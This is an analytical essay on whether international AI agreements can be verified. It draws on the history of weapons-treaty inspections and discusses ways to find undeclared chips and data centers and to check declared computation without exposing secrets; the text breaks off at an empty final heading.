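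In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside experts argued for years about whether to believe them. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's second-ranking official, moved to the United States in 1992 and revealed more.

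American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, knowing what the defector Pasechnik had told his debriefers. They saw suspicious equipment, including a chamber for testing explosives, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. In 1992 Russia admitted that the Soviet programme had broken the treaty and agreed to reciprocal visits with Britain and the United States. The arrangement collapsed within a few years, partly because Russia would not open its military laboratories. The visits suggest that inspectors can gather useful evidence even when they cannot prove a violation, though these inspectors would probably have had much more trouble without a defector to tell them where to look.

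In 1995 negotiators began work on a protocol that would add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages, which required states to declare certain laboratories and provided for routine visits, investigations of suspected breaches and a new international agency. That July the United States rejected the draft and said no further changes could make it acceptable. American officials argued that it would not reliably catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets, a commercial concern that Wasil and colleagues also cite. In December the review conference broke up after the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

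Formal discussion of verification resumed only after December 2022, when the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group can continue until the next review conference, due by 2027. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. As of August 2026, Daley notes, the convention still had no standing verification system.

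AI could plausibly help by searching scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images for inconsistencies with a state's declarations. It could direct inspectors to suspicious laboratories, but the treaty would first need to give the inspectors access. Better analysis could also make governments less willing to share data. Daley warns that software capable of detecting a forbidden AI training run could infer other secrets from the same records, including some that are not apparent when inspectors collect the records. People who run biological laboratories would have similar reasons to worry about sharing their records.

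### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) offer a general explanation for why governments can verify limits on some technologies but not others. They rate each technology on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability depends on how much military and civilian versions differ in appearance, production and deployment, and how quickly someone can convert one into the other. Integration depends on how many military and civilian activities use the technology and how cheaply it can spread.

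When a technology's military uses are hard to tell apart from its civilian ones, outsiders need closer inspection to detect cheating. When the technology is widely integrated, closer inspection exposes more unrelated secrets. Either problem may be manageable alone, but Vaynman and Volpe place technologies with both in a "dead zone". They tested the theory on 24 military technologies, which gave 29 cases because some changed category over time.

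| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 (2 cases) | Secrets are at risk, but states can often watch from outside: warships (16 cases) |
| Hard to distinguish | States need inspections but can tolerate them: nuclear and chemical technology (6 cases) | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology (5 cases) |

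A technology can become easier to control over time, as long-range missiles did. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing missile numbers. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and spacecraft, so American negotiators wanted to inspect both, and Soviet negotiators refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits that each could check by satellite.

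Space technology became harder to control during the same decade. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both superpowers increasingly relied on satellites for military and civilian work. They tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree to limit anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe trace the failures largely to problems with verification. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might reveal too much about American space systems.

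The Chemical Weapons Convention fits the theory if military integration matters most. Vaynman and Volpe judge military and civilian uses of chemical technology hard to tell apart, but they classify the technology as niche because armed forces confined chemical weapons to specialised units. They acknowledge that civilian chemistry is widespread and that companies pushed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets. On this reading, governments could accept factory inspections because the secrets at risk were mostly commercial and managed access protected them well enough.

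The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder case for Vaynman and Volpe's theory. They put biotechnology since 1953 in the "dead zone", where they expect arms control to fail, yet a treaty exists. They count the treaty as support for their theory because its verification is so weak. Counting it that way is reasonable if the theory is about which agreements can be verified, but it makes the broader claim about which agreements are possible harder to disprove.

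The article also describes chemical and biological weapons in the same way, as niche weapons whose related civilian technologies are integrated into the economy, so its theory cannot by itself explain why only the chemical weapons convention has inspectors. If low military integration makes inspections tolerable, biological inspections should be tolerable too, and if high civilian integration makes them intolerable, the OPCW should not be able to inspect chemical plants. The theory might still hold if it accounted for other differences between the two. For instance, biological defence laboratories handle dangerous pathogens for permitted reasons, and a weapons maker can destroy a culture and regrow it from a small sample.

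### The case for politics

Daley attributes the failure of the biological protocol partly to "ordinary politics", including disputes over commercial confidentiality, biological defence and export controls. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen restrictions on trade in biological equipment, while Western governments wanted to keep them. The United States was also running secret defensive research projects that it did not want foreign inspectors to see.

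Industry also supported the chemical treaty more than the biological protocol. American chemical companies helped design the inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention and hosted trial visits during the negotiations. They later lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention, partly because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. American drug companies were much more hostile to routine visits under the biological protocol. They feared that inspectors could learn about valuable products and production methods, and they would not have lost comparable sales if the United States stayed out.

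The best evidence for the political explanation is that governments with similar technology reached different conclusions. European countries with large pharmaceutical industries were broadly willing to accept a protocol based on the 2001 draft. Biotechnology therefore left agreement possible, but it gave opponents strong arguments, since inspectors could have missed a weapons programme and could have learned commercial secrets. Daley takes a similar view, that the technology made the politics harder. A workable inspection method for AI would likewise help but would not guarantee a treaty, especially if leading companies opposed one.

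### Where AI belongs on the two scales

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They reason that military and civilian AI will look alike from outside, and that inspecting its inner workings would expose secrets across the armed forces and the economy. However, the 24 technologies they studied are all weapons or weapons platforms. They left out components and supporting technologies, such as microprocessors, because states have had little reason to limit them. Their data are therefore better evidence about military uses of AI than about a limit on training frontier models. Whether a treaty can govern AI depends on which part of AI it tries to control.

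| | Distinguishability | Integration | Closest older example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Medium: the scale is visible, the purpose is not | High: many users share the same clusters | Between missile silos and biotechnology |
| Inference | Low: the same model handles harmless and harmful requests | Very high: businesses, governments and the public use it | Cyber weapons |
| Small models | Very low: they can run on an ordinary computer | Very high: they are cheap to copy and adapt | Pathogens in a small laboratory |

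How well inspectors could enforce a treaty on large training runs depends heavily on how negotiators write the rule. Inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban on training models for military use, since the same model might write software for a bank and plan operations for an army. A limit on the size of a training run would be easier to check, because inspectors would need to measure only the amount of computing used. Daley places large training clusters between fixed missiles and biotechnology, because they are easy to see but have many uses.

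States could make training easier to distinguish from other computing by confining large runs to dedicated, declared sites, much as missiles became easier to identify once they were in silos. Inspectors would also see fewer unrelated secrets. But dedicated sites would be expensive, since companies like to move chips between training and other work as demand changes, and inspections could still expose training methods that are valuable to competitors.

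Inference is much closer to the dead zone. A chip running a model for a hospital looks the same from outside as a chip running one for a cyberattack, and telling them apart might require reading users' requests. But a treaty that ignored inference would leave a large gap, because models can gain abilities from extra computing time after training. Inspectors might still be able to check the total amount of inference at a large data center, but not what people were using it for.

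Small models are even harder to monitor. Once someone has published the weights of a model that fits on a laptop, inspectors have no distinctive building to visit. An inspectorate could try to prevent dangerous small models from being trained, but developers often make small models by training them on the output of larger ones, which takes comparatively little compute.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate behaviour when they cannot verify limits on a technology itself. The 1925 Geneva Protocol did this for chemical and biological weapons by banning their use in war but not their possession. An AI equivalent might forbid using AI systems to attack hospitals or power grids. Other states could often observe the effects of an attack without inspecting any computers, though they might not know who was responsible. Vaynman and Volpe concede that states could respond to a violation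 only after the damage was done, which would help little if the first violation were catastrophic.

### Would the chemical model work for AI?

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from 2010 to 2018, argue that the world has governed global dangers before and must do the same for AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good precedent for optimists. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, calls it one of the most successful disarmament treaties, despite serious violations. The treaty also shows that private companies can operate under international inspection, even when their products are legal and their methods are secret.

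Andersson Sundén and colleagues object that sarin has no civilian use, whereas a cluster of AI chips can train medical models as well as cyberweapons. The contrast is somewhat unfair, because sarin is a finished weapon and a chip is a piece of equipment. A data center is more like a chemical plant, which also has many legitimate uses. OPCW inspectors made 130 visits to general chemical plants in 2025, which shows that they can work in such places.

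The objection is stronger when applied to what inspectors look for. They can test for a listed substance at a chemical plant, but at a data center, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues put it, they would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Evaluators can test a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, for example, but the result may depend on the tools they give it and how long they let it run. A model that passes could also become dangerous after further training or when someone finds a better way to use it, a problem inspectors do not face when they test a chemical sample for sarin.

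Under a compute limit, AI inspectors could check a quantity instead of judging a capability, which would make their work more like that of chemical inspectors. But the amount of compute is a far rougher guide to danger than the presence of sarin. The chemical weapons treaty is therefore most useful as a model for organising visits to large data centers and protecting their secrets. It helps much less with deciding which AI systems to forbid, or with finding the ones that can run almost anywhere.

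## Finding undeclared chips and data centers

The second premise in the case against AI treaties is that outsiders cannot observe a breach well enough. Even at a declared data center, other governments would have difficulty working out what the chips are doing. If a state has not declared the site, they must find it first.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing an AI agreement into three jobs: keeping declared chips within the rules, making sure new chips go only to declared sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, hidden sites can be smaller and so leave fewer traces.

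### The size of a forbidden training run

Suppose that a treaty forbids training runs of $10^{26}$ operations or more, and a government secretly carries out a run of exactly that size in 100 days, or $8.64 \times 10^6$ seconds. Each of its chips can perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, roughly the speed of an NVIDIA H100, but achieves only 40 per cent of that in practice. The number of chips it needs is

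$$N = \frac{10^{26}}{(8.64 \times 10^{6}) \times (0.4 \times 10^{15})} \approx 29{,}000$$

If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 40 megawatts (MW).

The secret site would need about 4 per cent as much power as the largest AI data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle at about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

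It would not stand out among ordinary industrial loads either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

A treaty's threshold therefore largely determines how visible a breach would be. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed four proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. The table applies the same assumptions to each size of training run.

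| Operations in 100 days | Chips | Power | Comparable load |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 290 | 0.4 MW | About 370 American homes |
| $10^{25}$ | 2,900 | 4 MW | About 3,700 American homes |
| $10^{26}$ | 29,000 | 40 MW | Half an average American cryptocurrency mine |
| $10^{27}$ | 290,000 | 400 MW | Half of San Diego |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement from MIRI, sets the lowest limit and would also monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Nobody could find a cluster that small from space, so the draft relies on tracking the chips.

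Better hardware also reduces the power an undeclared data center needs, which makes it harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the 40 MW run would need only about 10 MW after three years, even if the compute threshold never went out of date.

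### Satellites, heat and electricity

Satellite images do not show chips, but they do show the equipment that powers and cools them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a modern AI data center usually differs from a warehouse or factory in having large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts can estimate the power that its computers use from the cooling equipment:

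$$\text{computer power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

Analysts can estimate a site's power use from its cooling capacity, with an allowance for heat from other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building gave almost exactly the same figure. The analysts expect about 80 per cent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method can fail badly when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

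The method also works on Chinese sites. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered its estimates for Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from 184 to 170 MW of power and from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity (the number of H100s that would do the same work). Huawei's chips use more electricity per operation than NVIDIA's. The imaginary run would need roughly 60 MW at Horinger's efficiency, so a country without access to the best chips would have a harder time hiding it.

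But Horinger is publicly known. Epoch AI learns of most sites from news reports, company announcements and other databases, then studies them using images and permits. As of December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent, and warned that it often misses sites below 100 MW. Intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts, but a government hiding a data center would not announce it.

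Researchers disagree about how much satellite images can add. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The study argues that images can still provide an independent check on construction and a rough estimate of capacity. Images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, revealed activity that did not match company announcements. However, the study covers data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, which are larger than the imaginary secret site.

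Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centers down to about 10 MW. They rely on a test of image-recognition software that found every data center above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Larger sites are easier to identify partly because they often have cooling towers, which are rare on small buildings. Sites below 10 MW can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. They caution that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, and it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

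Thermal imaging offers another clue, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a finished data center is operating. But many factories also give off heat, and a state suspected of hiding data centers can keep foreign drones out of its airspace.

Electricity records can also help, because a data center draws nearly constant power day and night, whereas demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls. Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have equally steady demand, so the pattern can only narrow the search. Outsiders also need the power company's cooperation, or spies, to see the records. Investigators looking for a 10 MW AI site would have to distinguish it from several hundred other large data centers as well as the factories and mines. For a 0.1 MW site, the candidates would include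 millions of ordinary businesses.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on chips instead of data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Most data centers, by contrast, do ordinary computing, and some contain government systems that no state would want foreigners to inspect. Tracking chips also helps when developers train one model across several sites that are each too small to attract attention. This approach depends on never losing track of the chips, since a stolen chip looks much like other computer equipment.

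In a chip register, owners would report each chip's location and any change of ownership. Registering new chips would be fairly simple, but millions of chips have already left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If these were as fast as H100s, they could perform about 34 runs like the imaginary one at once.

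Chip smuggling offers a real test of sales and customs records. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, yet Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI compute. The 90 per cent range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and press reports allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch AI assumed that such allegations cover 10 to 80 per cent of the total, with a central guess of 25 per cent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It combined the result with a separate estimate based on the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their sales.

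One of these cases resembles an inventory check. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, a Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 would give an inspectorate good reason to ask where the missing chips were, though it does not prove that they went to China.

Customs records are better for tracing the routes of restricted chips than for estimating quantities. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. These shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, whereas a single American indictment alleges that $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted.

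Smuggling may make undeclared chips look harder to find than they would be under a treaty. China never agreed to the American restrictions, and dealers there can sell the chips legally. Parties to a treaty would have promised to share records and stop such sales. But a government that secretly broke the treaty could hide chips with the help of its own customs service and intelligence agencies, which ordinary smugglers don't have.

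### Inspections and location checks

Inspectors could verify a register by visiting declared data centers, where they would not need to count every chip. If a fraction $f$ of the declared chips is missing and inspectors look for $n$ serial numbers chosen at random, their chance of discovering at least one missing chip is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly moved 29,000 of them elsewhere, so that $f = 0.029$. Inspectors who looked for only 102 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that at least one was missing. They would then have to rule out breakdowns and clerical errors.

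Scher and Thiergart say that governments could start such inspections almost immediately, because they need no new technology. But counting declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones. Inspectors would have to compare a state's first declaration carefully with sales records, because the state might have set some chips aside before making it.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after a time $t$ must have come from within a distance

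$$d \leq \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. Real networks are slower than light, so the method cannot identify a building, but measurements from several servers can narrow down the region. A state might prefer this to inspection because it reveals less about its facilities.

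The check works only if the reply comes from the chip being checked. Each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips could protect their keys against the most capable governments. They estimated that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop, and that replacing the chips already in use would take longer. A tamper-proof device fitted beside existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their work still describes current chips as not secure enough for this purpose.

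### Insiders and spies

Any of the people who build a secret data center, install its chips or keep it running might report it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests rewarding whistleblowers, as American financial regulators do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million in total after a $415 million settlement.

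Even a small chance that each employee will report a secret site adds up quickly if those chances are independent. If 200 people know about a site and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87 per cent. But the chances are not independent when a government selects loyal staff, watches them and punishes their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, stayed largely hidden for well over a decade despite its tens of thousands of employees.

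Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person, because a state might stop its employees from contacting foreigners. The interviews would cover staff at declared laboratories and chip factories, some of whom might know that colleagues or equipment had gone elsewhere.

Intelligence agencies can also recruit people inside a programme without the state's consent. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will flood the world with false information and may make electronic communications less secure. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign spies will operate. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that American intelligence agencies share more information about chip smuggling with the officials who enforce export controls.

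### Why several layers work better than one

Wasil and colleagues group ten methods by the cooperation they require.

| Cooperation required | Methods |
|---|---|
| None from the suspected state | Satellite and thermal imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
| The state admits inspectors | Visits to data centers, chip factories and AI developers |
| Chipmakers follow agreed designs | Location tracking, automatic reports of forbidden use |

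Financial intelligence means asking banks to report unusually large purchases of AI hardware, much as they already report suspected money laundering.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification. The first consists of security features built into the chips. Two more use devices outside the chips, one to record data passing between chips and the other to measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement because they consider them less reliable than the six layers.

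Devices at a declared data center cannot by themselves reveal a secret one, so the three layers that depend on people matter most for finding hidden sites. Those layers are also the closest to being ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The technical layers would still help indirectly by making it harder to divert declared chips to a secret site.

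The value of having several layers comes from their independence. If layer $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of detecting a hidden site, and the layers fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots(1 - p_6)$$

Six layers of detection that each have a 30 per cent chance of finding an undeclared site would together have an 88 per cent chance if they failed independently. If they all depended on the same information, such as one incomplete list of chip buyers, they could all fail together, and the combined chance might be little better than 30 per cent. Satellite analysts, customs officers and employees observe different things, so they are unlikely to miss a site for the same reason.

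Evading one layer of detection can make another more effective. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* gives the example of a training run spread over tens of thousands of small installations. None of the installations would look unusual from space, but technicians would have to visit each one, and any technician might reveal the operation.

More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of six independent layers wrongly raised suspicion once in twenty years on average, a country that obeyed the rules would face at least one false alarm in about a quarter of years. An agreement therefore needs a way to investigate suspicions without treating every alarm as a breach. Challenge inspections could provide one, but no government has ever requested such an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

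### How much could stay hidden

Some researchers are very confident that outsiders could find undeclared sites, and others are more cautious. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody concealed them. The two cannot rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 would stay hidden if they were actively concealed, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. The imaginary site, with 29,000 chips, falls within that range. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it managed to acquire them.

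The most optimistic estimates come from supporters of Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips by inspecting giant data centers and tracing the rest through customer records. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that states could declare. These figures depend on both governments cooperating and on sellers' records being good enough to trace chips to their final owners. The scale of smuggling makes it doubtful that the records are good enough, though a Chinese government that wanted an agreement could declare many of the smuggled chips.

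Even if 98.5 per cent of 20 million chips were accounted for, the remaining 300,000 would be enough for about ten of the imaginary runs at once. Rodriguez and Cox report the counterargument that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with projects run openly. This is reassuring if the main danger is that a cheat will take the lead, but less so if any model above a certain level of capability is dangerous, because a secret project could then cause a disaster while remaining far behind.

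There is less evidence about how long detection would take. Large data centers take months or years to build, and satellites can photograph the construction, so other governments might learn of a new site before it opened. They wouldn't get that warning if the chips went into an existing building. C4ADS published its smuggling findings in September 2026, between nine months and more than three years after the shipments. Governments can act sooner than the public record suggests, as in the $2.5 billion case, where American officials had blocked shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment. But the hypothetical training run lasts only 100 days, so evidence that took a year to gather would arrive after the model was finished.

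### Is visible hardware a good enough guide?

MIRI, which supports compute limits, calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for what a model can do, because the most capable models tend to be those trained at the largest scale. Scher and Thiergart add that a developer with more chips can usually benefit from better methods too. So if a treaty aims to control whichever models are most capable at the time, governments may need to watch only those with the most compute. The largest sites are also becoming easier to see as they grow. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the biggest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

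Sceptics point out that some of the most important changes leave no mark on hardware. A researcher who finds a more efficient training method may not need new chips, and satellites cannot detect the discovery. MIRI's draft agreement would therefore restrict some research as well as large training runs, though MIRI concedes that new methods could weaken the agreement. Outsiders also would not notice from the hardware that someone had copied a finished model. Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors could confirm compliance with a compute limit without establishing that the limit had made anyone safer.

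Tracking hardware is therefore a better way to identify who could soon train a leading model than who already has a dangerous one. A treaty to slow the largest projects could rely on hardware tracking for some years, especially with a threshold near $10^{27}$ operations. But this method would not be enough to prevent everyone from having a particular capability, because that capability would eventually require too little hardware to detect.

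Even if inspectors knew where every chip was, they would also need to check what the chips were doing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's, which implies that Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s. At the same 40 per cent utilization, it could complete the imaginary 100-day run in about two and a half days. A government with a declared data center of that size would hardly need a secret one if nobody checked how it was used.

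## Checking declared AI work without exposing secrets

A government with a huge declared data center has to convince its rivals that nobody is using it for a forbidden training run. The simplest proof would be to give inspectors a full record of what the chips compute, but no government is likely to open that record to a rival, because it would contain model weights, training methods, customers' data and perhaps military plans.

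### Why arms control is rare

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this kind of problem explains why states so rarely agree to limit arms. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is most severe where satellites are not enough and inspectors must enter buildings in which permitted and forbidden work happen side by side, as they would in a data center.

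A simplified version of the argument shows when no level of access suits both sides. Suppose a state would gain $G$ from cheating if nobody noticed and lose $C$ if the other side caught it. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection is at least

$$p = \frac{G}{G + C}$$

A 20 per cent chance of detection is enough if the gain is a quarter of the loss, but inspectors need an 80 per cent chance if the gain is four times the loss.

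Now let $a$ be the amount of access, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Each unit of access adds $d$ to the chance of detection and costs the host $e$ in exposed secrets, while the agreement as a whole is worth $B$ to the host. The inspecting side needs $a$ to be at least $p/d$, and the host will accept no more than $B/e$. A deal is possible only if

$$\frac{p}{d} \leq \frac{B}{e}$$

If $d = 1$, $e = 10$ and $B = 5$, the host will accept access up to 0.5. An inspector who needs a 20 per cent chance of detection can accept any level between 0.2 and 0.5, but if the inspector needs 80 per cent, no level is acceptable to both sides. Both governments may sincerely want an agreement and still fail to reach one. Better technology can make agreement possible by raising $d$ or lowering $e$, which is what most research on AI verification tries to do.

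### Watching the gate

Arms inspectors have often avoided exposing secrets by measuring something narrow. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that for thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, to make sure none carried a banned SS-20 missile. They could do this from the gate, without seeing how the factory worked.

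Nuclear laboratories have tried something similar with warheads, using devices called information barriers. These take a revealing measurement, such as a warhead's radiation, and show inspectors only whether the object passed. Inspectors may compare the object with a warhead already known to be genuine. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that the more detailed measurements contain so much data that it is hard to prove they hold no secrets. Both sides must also trust the electronics, and after three decades of work, researchers have achieved this only with extremely simple ones.

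AI inspectors would need to run far more complex checks than a radiation test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that they also lack an objective physical measurement of danger. The leading proposals therefore focus on the more tractable question of whether the chips did the work their owner declared.

### From sealed record to verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from MIRI, presents one of the more detailed plans. It assumes the worst case, in which each government works with all its own companies and has the world's best hackers. The verification equipment should fit existing data centers and ideally cost less than 1 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors.

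The operator first isolates groups of chips, perhaps a few hundred at a time, so that all their outside communication runs through a few cables. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic and computes its hash, a short string of characters that identifies the data. Changing one letter of a file changes its hash completely, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash or create a second file with the same hash.

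The tap sends the other government only the hashes, and the operator keeps the original data. This commits the operator to a record without revealing it. The operator also computes the hashes independently to confirm that the tap is not sending anything else. A rigged tap could still hide a message in the timing of its signals, so the operator's own equipment retransmits them in batches or at random intervals. The operator then writes a manifest listing what each stretch of traffic was supposed to be, such as the reply to a user's question.

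Later, perhaps much later, the inspecting government picks some hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data center. This set contains at least three clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspecting government and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether the original computation followed the rules, for instance by using only approved models. The clusters' results must agree before any information leaves the sealed set. If they find no problem, the inspecting government might learn only which hashes they checked.

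An operator who cannot produce matching data fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different result, or the clusters disagree, the two governments have to investigate, since the cause could be a fault or a lie.

Repeating a computation exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they go. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and the order depends on details such as how many requests a chip handles together. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce these rounding differences. Cankaya reports a demonstration on Qwen3 4B, a small model with about four billion weights, using software not yet optimised for speed.

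*Verde* (2025) describes how a referee can settle a dispute between two parties over the result of a computation. The parties compare hashes of intermediate stages to find the first step where their hashes differ, and then the first operation within that step where they differ. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, suggests moving the checks to a separate data center that both sides have verified. This would also help protect the inspectors' tests, which may be secret too, as *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons itself contains dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw it in advance could train the model to pass. But using a separate data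 center requires the operator to send sensitive data out of its own building. Cankaya's arrangement avoids this but requires guarding a sealed room in every monitored facility.

### How much a sample can prove

Repeating all of a data center's work would be very expensive, but inspectors can check a random sample instead. The number of checks they need depends on how rare a violation they want to catch, not on the size of the data center. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false and every check is reliable, 3,000 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

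Operators might eventually replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result and reveal nothing about its private inputs beyond what the result implies. In one test, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 word fragments, so it could produce about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya applies this figure to a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If the operator set aside 100 chips to produce proofs, a day without a failed proof would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules.

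This is less strict than it sounds, because 0.028 per cent of 17 billion is nearly five million requests. Repeated audits would catch a persistent violation. If 0.01 per cent of requests were forbidden, for example, the chance of detection would be about 66 per cent on the first day and 96 per cent within three days. But a single request for help with a weapon would almost certainly escape detection. Sampling is therefore much better suited to limits on large training runs, which consist of vast numbers of operations, than to rules about individual misuse.

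Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips to produce the same number of proofs, if the computation required keeps growing as slowly as it did in the tests. Standard proofs also reveal the model's architecture, and nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce AI chips' rounding efficiently inside a proof.

Reliability matters as much as cost. With 11,000 checks a day, an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce a false alarm about every nine days. Too many false alarms would weaken the agreement, and a cheat could dismiss a real detection as another malfunction.

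### Work missing from the record

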